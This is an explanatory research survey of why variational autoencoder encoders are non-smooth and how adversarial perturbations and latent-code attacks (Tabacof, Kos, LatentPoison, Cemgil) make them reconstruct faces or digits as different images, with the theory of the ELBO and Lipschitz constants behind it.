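# Why the encoders of variational autoencoders are non-smooth, and how attacks use this to reach a different identity

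## What a VAE's encoder does, and what smoothness means

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph of a face, into a short vector of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that vector. The rebuilt picture is normally a rough copy of the same face. But an attacker can alter the photograph so slightly that a person still recognises the face, while the rebuilt picture shows somebody else. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, using a VAE trained on CelebA, a large collection of labelled face photographs.

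Either the encoder or the decoder could cause a VAE to rebuild two nearly identical photographs as different faces. The encoder, which compresses each photograph into a vector, may send the two photographs to distant vectors. The decoder, which rebuilds a photograph from its vector, may turn two nearly identical vectors into different faces. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the encoder, which they describe as not smooth.

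### One face through the model

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. A colour photograph of a face, 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high with three colour values per pixel, is a list x of 12,288 numbers. The encoder takes this list and returns two much shorter ones, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). If the latent code, the vector that represents the face, has 64 entries, the encoder returns 128 numbers. These describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the codes that could represent the photograph, where μ(x) is the centre and σ(x) gives the spread along each of the 64 directions.

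The model then draws one code from that distribution:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · noise

The noise is a list of 64 random draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is multiplied by σ(x) entry by entry. Because all the randomness is in the noise term, the training procedure can calculate how z changes with μ(x) and σ(x) and adjust the encoder accordingly. The decoder, a network g, then maps z back to 12,288 numbers, called the reconstruction.

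A VAE uses the same encoder for every image. Kingma and Welling explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) that older methods of the same family ran a separate optimisation for each data point. A trained VAE instead produces a code in a single pass for any input of the right size, including a photograph that somebody has tampered with.

After training, many applications skip the random draw and use the mean, μ(x), as the code. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, attacked VAEs trained on three standard sets of small images, with 25 images for each model. They let the altered input affect only the mean, only the standard deviation, σ(x), or both. Attacks through the mean did more harm than attacks through the standard deviation, and when the input could affect both, most of the damage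 came through the mean.

### The training objective

Training adjusts both networks to maximise a quantity known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For one image x it is

ELBO(x) = average of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's Gaussian for the image, and the average is over codes z drawn from it. The first term measures reconstruction quality. With the usual Gaussian decoder, log p(x | z) equals −‖x − g(z)‖² / 2v plus a constant, where v is a fixed noise level, so the term is high when the rebuilt pixels are close to the originals. A smaller v makes pixel errors count for more.

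The second term involves the prior p(z), a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on any image. It is normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For these Gaussians it has a closed form, a sum over the entries of the code:

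½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the divergence but carries no information about the photograph. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 places the face precisely and adds about 3.8. The reconstruction and divergence terms therefore conflict. With the reconstruction term alone, the encoder could shrink σ(x) towards zero and scatter the codes anywhere. Every face would receive the same distribution if only the divergence term were used, so the decoder would have no information about which face to reconstruct. The β-VAE, a common variant, multiplies the divergence by a factor β, usually above 1: average of log p(x | z) − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

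The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image x under the whole model. The gap between them is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes that the decoder and prior imply for x, which is never negative. Raising the ELBO therefore tends to improve the model of the data and bring the encoder's distribution closer to the exact one, for the images used to compute it.

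### Who relies on the code

People use the code in place of the image because its 64 numbers are easier to work with than the image's 12,288. A common use is as the input to a classifier. Cemgil and colleagues froze a trained encoder, took μ(x) for each face, and trained a separate linear classifier for each of 17 attributes, such as whether the person wears a hat. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the code's entries and compares it with a threshold. It has no access to the pixels, so it cannot correct a wrong code, and a weak encoder makes every classifier built on it vulnerable.

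VAEs are also used for compression, and Kingma and Welling listed coding among the purposes of their method. If a sender transmits only the code and an attack has changed it, the receiver gets a plausible picture of the wrong person and has no original to compare it with. Reinforcement-learning researchers have used VAE encoders to process the observations of artificial agents, whose actions then depend on the code. Many image generators also work on a VAE's codes rather than directly on pixels.

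Some researchers have used VAEs to protect other systems. Camuto and colleagues note that VAEs attracted this use because earlier work found they withstand input perturbations better than autoencoders without the random draw. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) argue that the remaining weakness matters partly because a classifier that depends on a VAE for protection is exposed to attacks on the VAE. They also argue that the codes should capture meaningful factors of variation in the data, which a code fails to do if it changes drastically while the face stays the same.

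### Steep, but not broken

The standard measure of how violently a function can respond is its Lipschitz constant. For a function f it is the smallest number M for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ M · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The bars denote distance, so M is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. The local Lipschitz constant restricts the comparison to the surroundings of one input. For the encoder mean near a photograph x, it is the largest value of

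‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

over all changes δ up to a chosen size.

The sigmoid, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), illustrates both the Lipschitz constant and the local Lipschitz constant. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/4, the slope at its steepest point, x = 0. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a systematic review, proves this value and corrects an earlier published value of 1. Close to x = 5 the curve is almost flat, and the local constant is only about 0.007. Compressing the curve horizontally by a factor of 100, to s(100x), raises the Lipschitz constant to 25. Moving x from −0.05 to 0.05 then raises the output from 0.007 to 0.993, while around x = 1 the output hardly changes.

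The squeezed sigmoid is still continuous. A small enough change in x always produces a small change in the output, although the change in x now has to be very small. A function that equals 0 below x = 0 and 1 from there on is not continuous. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay 1 apart, so no finite M works. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) uses a classifier that splits space in half this way as its example of a function with no Lipschitz constant.

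Neural encoders, like the squeezed sigmoid, generally have a finite Lipschitz constant. A network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, is a chain of linear and piecewise-linear functions, and *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) proves that every such chain has a finite constant. Self-attention layers, which some newer encoders contain, are a partial exception. Luo and colleagues report that these layers have no finite constant over all possible inputs but do have one within any bounded region. Pixel values are bounded, so this finite constant exists for image inputs.

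Researchers call a VAE's encoder "non-smooth" when its local Lipschitz constant is very large near realistic inputs. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in this sense. In calculus, a smooth function is instead one with derivatives. A ReLU network has kinks where no derivative exists, but its local Lipschitz constant can still be small everywhere.

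Because a VAE's output varies continuously, it has no definite point of failure like the flip of an image classifier's label. Camuto and colleagues observe that any change to the input changes the reconstruction at least a little. Researchers must therefore decide how large a change in the output to tolerate, or attach a classifier to the code and check whether its label flips.

Deep networks can become steep because stretching accumulates from layer to layer. If ten layers each double some distances, the whole network may stretch a distance by as much as 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This product is only an upper bound, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Computing a network's exact maximum stretch, called its Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural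 Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares estimates of this constant for classifiers. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the layer-by-layer upper bound was 389, while the steepest slope at the training points was 136. A dense search over a million points found 144, close to the lower figure. For ResNet50, a large image classifier, the upper bound exceeded the slope-based estimate by about 40 orders of magnitude. Slopes measured near real data are thus more informative, though they can miss a steep spot between the points tested.

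They also found that the Lipschitz constant grew during training, by a factor of 63 on the slope-based estimate in one small network, even though no term in the objective rewarded steepness. They noted that a very small constant is undesirable too. A function whose constant is close to zero gives nearly the same output for every input, so an encoder like that could not distinguish two people.

### Perturbations and the search for them

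An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, limited in size, that an attacker adds to an input to produce a wrong output. The limit is called the attack radius, ε, and interpreting it requires knowing the norm, the rule for measuring size. Two norms are common in work on VAEs. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 under this norm lets the attacker change every value by up to 0.1. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

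The same numerical limit allows very different attacks under the two rules. Shifting all 12,288 values of the example photograph by 0.1 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 11. A Euclidean radius of 3, which Barrett and colleagues use in one demonstration, excludes that perturbation but allows an attacker to change nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

If the attack radius ε is measured in Euclidean length, the code can move no further than ε times the local Lipschitz constant. Two codes drawn at random from a 64-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about 11 apart. If the codes of real faces were spread out like the prior, an attacker with a Euclidean radius of 3 could move one face's code to another's only where the encoder stretches distances nearly fourfold. Changing a classifier's output may take a much smaller move, since the attacker only has to push the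 code across the nearest threshold.

A large constant shows that a harmful direction exists, and the attacker still has to find it among thousands of dimensions. Random noise will usually miss it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which assumes that the attacker has full access to the network. The attacker first chooses a quantity to increase, such as the distance between the new code and the old one, or the error of a classifier that reads the code. In the version for the maximum norm, which the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) implements for classifiers, the search runs as follows:

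1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the attack radius.
2. Calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the chosen quantity, and move every value a small step in that direction.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region by trimming any change larger than ε, and return to step 2.

For the Euclidean norm, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown longer.

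PGD can stop at one perturbation when a better one exists, so attackers repeat it from several random starts. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need thousands of steps to measure a model's robustness accurately. The usual score is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the attack finds no perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. In their work on smooth encoders, Cemgil and colleagues ran 100 steps from each of 10 starting points and found that weaker attacks, such as 50 steps from a single start, typically gave much higher adversarial accuracy. A high score may therefore mean that the encoder is robust or that the search ended too soon.

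## The first attacks on encoders, 2016 to 2018

By 2016 researchers could make image classifiers fail with barely visible perturbations. They had considered autoencoders mainly as a possible defence, since passing a picture through one might remove the perturbation. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, attacked the autoencoder itself. They tried to alter a picture slightly so that the autoencoder would reconstruct it as a picture of something else, which they had chosen beforehand.

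### Matching the code of another image

They first searched for a perturbation that would bring the pixels of the reconstruction close to the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then turned to the latent code. The decoder receives only the code, so an input that has the target's code will come out as the target. Sara Sabour and colleagues had manipulated the hidden layers of classifiers in a similar way in 2015.

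With x for the original image, x_t for the target and δ for the perturbation, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

D( code of x + δ, code of x_t ) + C · ‖δ‖

while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. D measures how far apart the two codes are. The second term penalises large perturbations, and the constant C sets its weight. When C is very small the search reaches the target's code at any cost to the picture, and when C is very large it leaves the picture alone. The weights of the encoder and decoder stay fixed throughout.

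For an ordinary autoencoder, whose code is a single vector, Euclidean distance served as D. A VAE's encoder returns a Gaussian, and there the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians worked better. Tabacof (2017), in *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, his master's dissertation, gives the divergence as running from the target's distribution to the altered image's, and squares the length of the perturbation. For each entry of the code, a gap between the two means adds

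(μ_target − μ_altered)² / 2σ²

where σ is the standard deviation for the altered image. A gap of 1 adds 0.5 if σ is 1, and 50 if σ is 0.1. The search is therefore under most pressure to correct the entries that the encoder specifies most precisely.

This objective penalizes large perturbations, whereas PGD keeps the perturbation within a fixed radius. Tabacof and his co-authors found that strictly limiting the change to each pixel was too restrictive, because the reconstructions then stayed visibly different from the target.

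### A steady price for similarity

The group used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The codes had 20 entries for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. They ran the attack on 25 random pairs of original and target, using 100 values of C from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰ for each pair. They then compared the size of the perturbation with the remaining distance between the reconstruction and the target.

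Perturbations as small as those that mislead classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. Getting a reconstruction very close to the target required heavily distorting the input. By tuning C by hand, the researchers could keep the altered picture similar to the original while bringing the reconstruction closer to the target. Between the extremes, similarity to the target increased almost linearly with distortion. This trend ended at what they called a hinge, where the altered image's code was essentially the same as the target's and further distortion brought the reconstruction no closer. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST were much more resistant than those trained on SVHN.

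Tabacof and colleagues had hoped that a small change to the input would cause a sudden, drastic change in the reconstruction, but they concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. Their own comparison with classifiers complicates that conclusion. The probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly as distortion increased, but the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is close to the raw score inside the network, rose in a straight line, as in the autoencoder. Raising a logit in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4 moves the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The sudden jump came from converting scores into probabilities, and the layers before that step behaved much like an autoencoder. A classifier that reads a VAE's code reintroduces the sudden jump, which later attacks on single attributes exploit.

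A straight trade-off also doesn't make an encoder smooth, since a straight line can be steep. The position of the hinge, where the trade-off curve bends, is a better indicator. The attack reached the target's code there, with much less distortion than it would take to turn the original picture into the target.

### Three attacks on a shared compression model

A second group, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), worked on the same idea at about the same time. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, begins with a reason to attack an autoencoder. In this scenario, a sender and a receiver share a VAE and save bandwidth by transmitting only latent codes. The attacker has a copy of the model but cannot tamper with the transmission. Instead, the attacker posts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and a sender who likes it encodes it and sends the code. The receiver decodes a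 different picture, perhaps a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The same attack works on stored data, such as compressed surveillance video that somebody analyses later.

They set out three attacks, each of which minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a second quantity.

- The classifier attack adds a classifier to the frozen encoder and trains it to read labels from the code. The attacker then perturbs the image until this classifier reports the wanted label, using any established attack on classifiers.
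- The VAE-loss attack takes the model's training loss and replaces the original image in the reconstruction term with the reconstruction of the target. It works on the output, so each step of the search has to run the decoder.
- The latent attack minimises the Euclidean distance between the altered image's code and the target's code.

Most of their results concern the VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a second network that learns to tell the VAE's outputs from real images. The VAE-GAN produces sharper images than a plain VAE. They used the encoder's mean as the code instead of drawing a random sample.

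On MNIST, the classifier attack reduced the added classifier's accuracy to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other. But the reconstructions often did not match the new labels, so a changed label is weak evidence of what the decoder will produce. Images whose label the attack had changed to 4 mostly came out looking like a 5. Kos and colleagues suggest that the classifier confidently labels codes unlike any in the training data, even though the decoder cannot turn them into plausible images.

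To score the reconstructions automatically, they encoded each one again and gave the new code to the classifier. By this measure, every latent attack aimed at a 0 succeeded, whichever digit it started from. Attacks aimed at an 8 all failed when the target was the code of one randomly chosen 8, but when the target was the average code of all the training 8s, they succeeded 12% to 100% of the time, depending on the starting digit. Success therefore depended heavily on the target as well as on the encoder.

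On SVHN, the latent attack produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. But the perturbations sometimes changed the digit a person would see in the input. The researchers inspected 12 altered images, 11 of which were reconstructed as a 0. Two of the 12 already looked like a 0 to a person, and two more could be read either way. In a control on MNIST, random noise of the same size as an attack's perturbations did not significantly change the reconstructions.

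The 2017 experiments on CelebA come closest to a change of identity. The images were 64 pixels square and the codes had 2,048 entries. Faces do not fall into natural classes, so the researchers judged the results by eye. With the latent attack, most reconstructions reflected the target face very well. The VAE-loss attack did better with a slightly smaller perturbation, whose Euclidean length was 8.98, compared with 9.78 for the latent attack. Both perturbations were substantial, not much smaller than a shift of 0.1 in every pixel value.

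Kos and colleagues concluded that the latent attack consistently gave the best results, but their CelebA results do not fit that summary, and on SVHN it produced the largest perturbations of the three attacks. It was the fastest, taking 236 seconds to alter a thousand MNIST images, against 734 for the VAE-loss attack. Tabacof's group had found that attacks on the output only blurred the picture, whereas Kos and colleagues found that they worked very well. Kos and colleagues pointed out that the earlier work did not describe its exact set-up.

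### Measuring resistance without a threshold

The two groups had no common measure of an attack's success. Tabacof and colleagues inspected graphs. Kos and colleagues scored attacks with a classifier, which needs labelled data and checks only whether the reconstruction belongs to the target's class, not whether it looks like the target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) proposed a single number, the area under the distortion–distortion curve.

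They calculate it for one pair of images at a time, running the attack with many values of C and plotting a point for each. The horizontal axis shows how far the attack has changed the input, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full distance between the original and the target. The vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction is from the target, from 1 for the reconstruction of the untouched original to 0 for the model's reconstruction of the target. The measure is the area under the line that joins the points. An area near 1 means the attack barely moved the reconstruction toward the target. If the line falls straight to 0 at half the full distance, the area is 0.25.

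They compared a VAE with fully connected layers, a VAE with convolutional layers, and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its image over several steps. At each step, DRAW's encoder also receives the remaining reconstruction error. Tabacof's group had suggested in 2016 that this feedback might make DRAW harder to attack. DRAW can also use an attention mechanism to work on one window of the image at a time. The new experiments covered DRAW with 1 and 16 steps, with and without attention, on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They tested each model with a small and a large code, and attacked both the code and the output. For every combination, they used 20 image pairs and 51 values of C.

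The table gives the areas multiplied by 100, so higher numbers mean more resistance. The averages cover all three datasets.

| Model | CelebA, attack on code | CelebA, attack on output | Average, attack on code | Average, attack on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 31 | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 28 | 24 | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 21 | 31 | 19 | 27 |
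| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 36 | 35 | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 81 | 29 | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 97 | 40 | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that DRAW resists attacks much better than the plain VAE, and that both recurrence and attention contribute. When the attack targets the code, DRAW scores 95 and the plain VAE 25. Most of this difference disappears when the attack targets the output. DRAW with sixteen steps and no attention then scores 26, no better than DRAW with a single step or the plain VAE, although attention still helps. Part of DRAW's apparent resistance therefore came from the weakness of the attack on the code, which failed to find perturbations that led DRAW to the target.

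The same results help settle the dispute about output attacks. Against the fully connected VAE, output attacks were about as effective as attacks on the code. The datasets are harder to rank because the text calls CelebA the hardest to attack, but the table puts it at 40 across all attacks, between MNIST at 47 and SVHN at 31.

None of the attacks produced a good likeness of the target without immediately visible distortion of the input. In 2018 the researchers still considered autoencoders hard to attack, and they had not determined why some models and datasets are harder to attack than others.

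### Attacks without a target

An attacker who only wants to ruin the reconstruction needs no target. Kos and colleagues tried this by maximising the distance between the codes of the altered and original images. This method normally failed to produce a reasonable picture, because the distance between codes can always grow and soon outweighs the penalty on the perturbation.

Later work replaced the penalty with a fixed attack radius:

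maximise ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) treats this as one of two typical untargeted attacks on autoencoders, the other being to maximise the change in the output. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) call the targeted version supervised and the untargeted version unsupervised. The untargeted objective is still in use. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses it against detectors that rely on how well an autoencoder rebuilds an image. Pushing the code far from its usual position makes the image harder to rebuild.

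The untargeted attack is also a direct test of smoothness. If ε is a Euclidean length, the distance the attack moves the code, divided by ε, is a lower bound on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. A targeted attack is harder because it has to move the code far and in the right direction.

### Changing the code after encoding

All these attacks alter the image so that the encoder produces the wrong code. *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) instead considers an attacker who sits between the sender and the receiver and changes the code, leaving the original image untouched.

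They trained VAEs on CelebA with codes of 200 entries and looked for one fixed vector, Δz, that would switch smiles on or off depending on whether it was added to a code or subtracted from it. To find it, they minimised a classifier's error on the decoded face, measured against the opposite label, plus a penalty on the size of Δz. The attacker needs the codes and the classifier's output, but not the VAE's weights. The same vector works on almost any face, whereas Kos and colleagues had to run a new search for every image.

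In one experiment, the VAE was trained before the attack, without smile labels. A separate classifier recognised the added smiles with an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of people who really were smiling. It recognised the removal of smiles with an average confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for reconstructions of people who really were not smiling. Unusually high confidence or an unusual code could reveal such an attack. If codes follow the prior, a shift of 5 in one entry moves it outside the range of 99.5% of normal values about 98% of the time, compared with about 4% for a shift of 1.

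Creswell and colleagues credit their success mainly to the nearly linear latent space, where a step in one direction has a similar effect on most faces. Unlike attacks on the input, this attack does not depend on how the encoder responds to small changes, because the attacker alters the code after encoding. A smoother encoder would therefore not stop it, and defenders have to secure the channel or check the codes instead.

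### Doubts about the encoder

By 2018 some researchers treated the encoder as the weak part of a VAE. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes a digit classifier with a separate VAE for each class. Its designers considered the encoder susceptible to adversarial perturbations, so they used it only in training. For each VAE, the system classifies a new image by trying 8,000 random codes in the decoder and improving the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then compares how well the VAEs account for the image.

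The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cited the attacks of Kos and colleagues as a warning against naively favouring generative models as a defence. The experiments had shown that attacks on encoders could succeed, but not why ordinary training left encoders vulnerable.

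## Why training leaves the encoder unconstrained between data points

In their 2020 work on smooth encoders, Cemgil and colleagues proposed that encoders are non-smooth because the ELBO evaluates them only on the training images. Ordinary training therefore does not directly constrain the codes of any other image, including the images attackers use, which can differ from a training image by only a faint pattern of noise.

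### The objective for a whole dataset

A VAE can produce a pair of an image x and a code z either by encoding a randomly chosen training image or by decoding a code drawn from the prior. Let π̂(x) be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N training images probability 1/N and every other image probability zero. Encoding produces the pair with probability π̂(x) · q(z | x), and decoding produces it with probability p(z) · p(x | z).

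The average ELBO over the training set is the average, over encoded pairs, of

log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x)

Subtracting log π̂(x) inside this average, and adding it back outside, gives

average ELBO = −KL( π̂(x) q(z | x) ‖ p(x | z) p(z) ) + average of log π̂(x)

The last term depends only on the dataset, so raising the ELBO is the same as bringing the encoded pairs closer to the decoded pairs. For continuous pixel values, the last term is not finite, so the identity is only formal. The left-hand side is still an average over only the N training images.

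The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights the discrepancy at each pair of image and latent code by the pair's probability under its first argument. That probability is zero for any image outside the training set, so the encoder's output there doesn't affect the divergence. The formula also includes only the encoder's values at the training images, not its slope. Two encoders that return the same mean and standard deviation for every training image therefore have the same ELBO when paired with the same decoder, even if one is nearly flat around each image and the other is extremely steep.

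### An example with five observations

Suppose there are only five possible observations, which are brightness levels numbered 1 to 5. The dataset contains observation 1 twice, observation 3 once and observation 5 twice, but never observations 2 or 4. There are three codes, A, B and C, each with a prior probability of 1/3. From A, the decoder produces observation 1 with probability 0.8 and observation 2 with probability 0.2. From B, it produces observation 3 with probability 0.8, and observations 2 and 4 with probability 0.1 each. From C, it produces observation 5 with probability 0.8 and observation 4 with probability 0.2.

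The encoder is a table with one row for each observation, and each row lists the probabilities of the three codes. If sᵢ is the count of observation i, the objective for the dataset is

sum over i of sᵢ · [ average of log p(i | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | i) ]

where the average is over codes drawn from row i. The table below gives one possible encoder, with the codes that the decoder and prior imply for comparison.

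| Observation | Count | Code from the encoder | Codes implied by the decoder | Contribution to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | A | −2.64 |
| 2 | 0 | C | A (2/3) or B (1/3) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | B | B | −1.32 |
| 4 | 0 | A | C (2/3) or B (1/3) | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | C | C | −2.64 |

Encoding observation 2 as C is as wrong as possible, since the decoder never produces observation 2 from C. But correcting the row would leave the total at about −6.6, because everything in the row, including its gradient, is multiplied by a count of zero. Training therefore never changes the row, and if the random initial values encode observation 2 as C, it stays that way. The smallest possible change in brightness, from 1 to 2, then moves the code from A to C.

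Cemgil and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They arranged the observations and the codes in circles to avoid edge effects. Each row of the encoder had a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, and each column of the decoder had a bell shape with its own centre. Because the tables stored these values directly, the encoder could represent any relation between observations and codes. The researchers drew a random sample from a known distribution, which left some observations with a count of zero, and maximised the ELBO.

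The model fitted the data reasonably well, and its decoder was smooth, so neighbouring codes produced similar observations. The encoder, however, was not smooth at all, and its output for observations missing from the sample depended entirely on the initial values. Adding a term that pulls the codes of nearby observations together produced a smoother encoder with a similar fit, so the model did not need a non-smooth encoder to fit the data well.

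Cemgil and colleagues' later paper on the autoencoding VAE compared the distributions of encoded and decoded pairs in a model of this kind. The two distributions matched closely only at the observations in the dataset. Elsewhere, neighbouring rows of the encoder gave quite different codes, even for observations that the decoder generated with high probability, so the model could not reliably re-encode its own samples.

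### Why the decoder comes out smooth

In the discrete model, all codes are equally likely under the prior, so shuffling the decoder's columns would not change the distribution of generated observations. That distribution therefore cannot explain why the decoder is smooth. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the noise that the encoder adds.

Each time a photograph x is used in training, the decoder receives μ(x) plus fresh noise. With a code of 64 entries and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, a typical draw lies about 0.8 from the mean, and two independent draws lie about 1.1 apart. The decoder has to return roughly the same photograph for all of these draws. If every reconstruction comes within a Euclidean distance of 5 of the original (about 0.045 per pixel value), any two reconstructions are at most 10 apart, so the decoder stretches the distance between two typical draws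 by a factor of at most about 9.

The divergence term of the ELBO keeps the encoder's noise from vanishing and pulls its means towards the centre of the prior. Cemgil and colleagues therefore expect the noisy regions around the training codes to cover most of the latent space between those codes, and the decoder to be smooth on each region.

This argument is looser than a Lipschitz bound because it concerns typical pairs of draws, so two codes much closer together could still decode differently. It also depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same calculation allows a stretch of about 900.

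*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) supports the argument in a different way. Averaging the objective over the encoder's noise leaves a penalty on the decoder's slopes. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (2021) describes this penalty as heavier in latent directions where the noise is larger.

Standard training adds noise to the codes but not to the images, so the encoder lacks the protection that this noise gives the decoder. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) point out in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* that the encoder receives the same images in every pass through the dataset, while the decoder is unlikely to receive the same code twice. Good samples are not evidence of a good encoder, because generating a sample means drawing a code from the prior and decoding it, without running the encoder.

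### From tables to networks

The table-like encoder has a separate row for every observation, but a neural network uses the same weights for all images, so an update made for one face also changes the codes of faces outside the training set. The finding that the table-like encoder learns nothing away from the data therefore does not directly apply to a neural network.

A linear encoder, μ(x) = Ax, is the opposite extreme. If the training images span the whole input space, their codes determine the matrix A, and with it the code of every other image. Cemgil and colleagues work out the best encoder for a linear decoder g(z) = Wz with noise variance v:

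μ(x) = (WᵀW + vI)⁻¹ Wᵀx

where I is the identity matrix. This encoder ignores any change to the image that is orthogonal to everything the decoder can produce, since Wᵀ maps such a change to zero. An attacker gains nothing by adding one.

But even in the linear case, the training images do not determine A in directions along which they do not vary. Real images vary little in most directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 directions out of 3,072 account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For MNIST, 86 directions out of 784 account for the same share.

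They then asked what happens in a two-layer ReLU classifier whose training data lie entirely within a flat subspace. Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, and any such combination lies within the subspace. The part of the weights orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the slope of the output in the orthogonal directions is at least

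√( kℓ / 2md )

Here d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of dimensions orthogonal to the data, m the number of neurons, and k the number of neurons active for a given input. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are orthogonal to the data, the slope is at least 0.47. When ℓ is also large compared with m, a small perturbation orthogonal to the data flips the label, and the same perturbation flips the labels of many inputs. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights, makes the network more robust to these perturbations.

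In this setting, the initial values therefore still influence a network with shared weights, but only in directions in which the data do not vary. The same calculation applies to the first layer of a VAE encoder if that layer is fully connected. The rest of the theorem may not transfer, because it concerns a classifier in which only the first layer learns, and because real photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Cemgil and colleagues trained their VAEs with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update of each weight separately and can therefore change the orthogonal part.

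The off-data argument proves that the ELBO is no higher for a smooth encoder than for a steep one when the two agree on the training images. It does not prove that training will produce the steep one. That depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser, and can only be settled by experiment. On MNIST, Cemgil and colleagues found that a convolutional encoder withstood attacks somewhat better than a fully connected one, but neither was robust.

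### Adding images between the data points

If gaps in the training data contribute to the problem, filling them should help. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) had already reported that the encoder overfitted the training images more than the decoder did in every model tested. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) gives a reason similar to the one above, which is that training improves the encoder's distributions for the training images but puts no explicit pressure on it to do so for new ones. Both papers concern unaltered test images, though, and an encoder can be inaccurate on new images without being steep.

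Xiao and colleagues also tested attacked images. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, on CIFAR-10. They then trained VAEs on its output instead of the original images. The diffusion model can generate any number of new images, so the encoder no longer received the same ones repeatedly. To measure robustness, they subtracted the similarity between the reconstructions of an original image and its attacked version from the similarity between the two images themselves. A large difference means that a small change to the input changed the output a lot.

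The VAEs trained on generated images had the smallest gap and the highest ELBO on test images. VAEs trained on altered copies of the original images came second, ahead of ordinary training. The number of different images mattered more than their origin, at least for the ELBO. Training on only as many generated images as there were originals gave the same result as ordinary training, while ten times as many gave nearly the full benefit.

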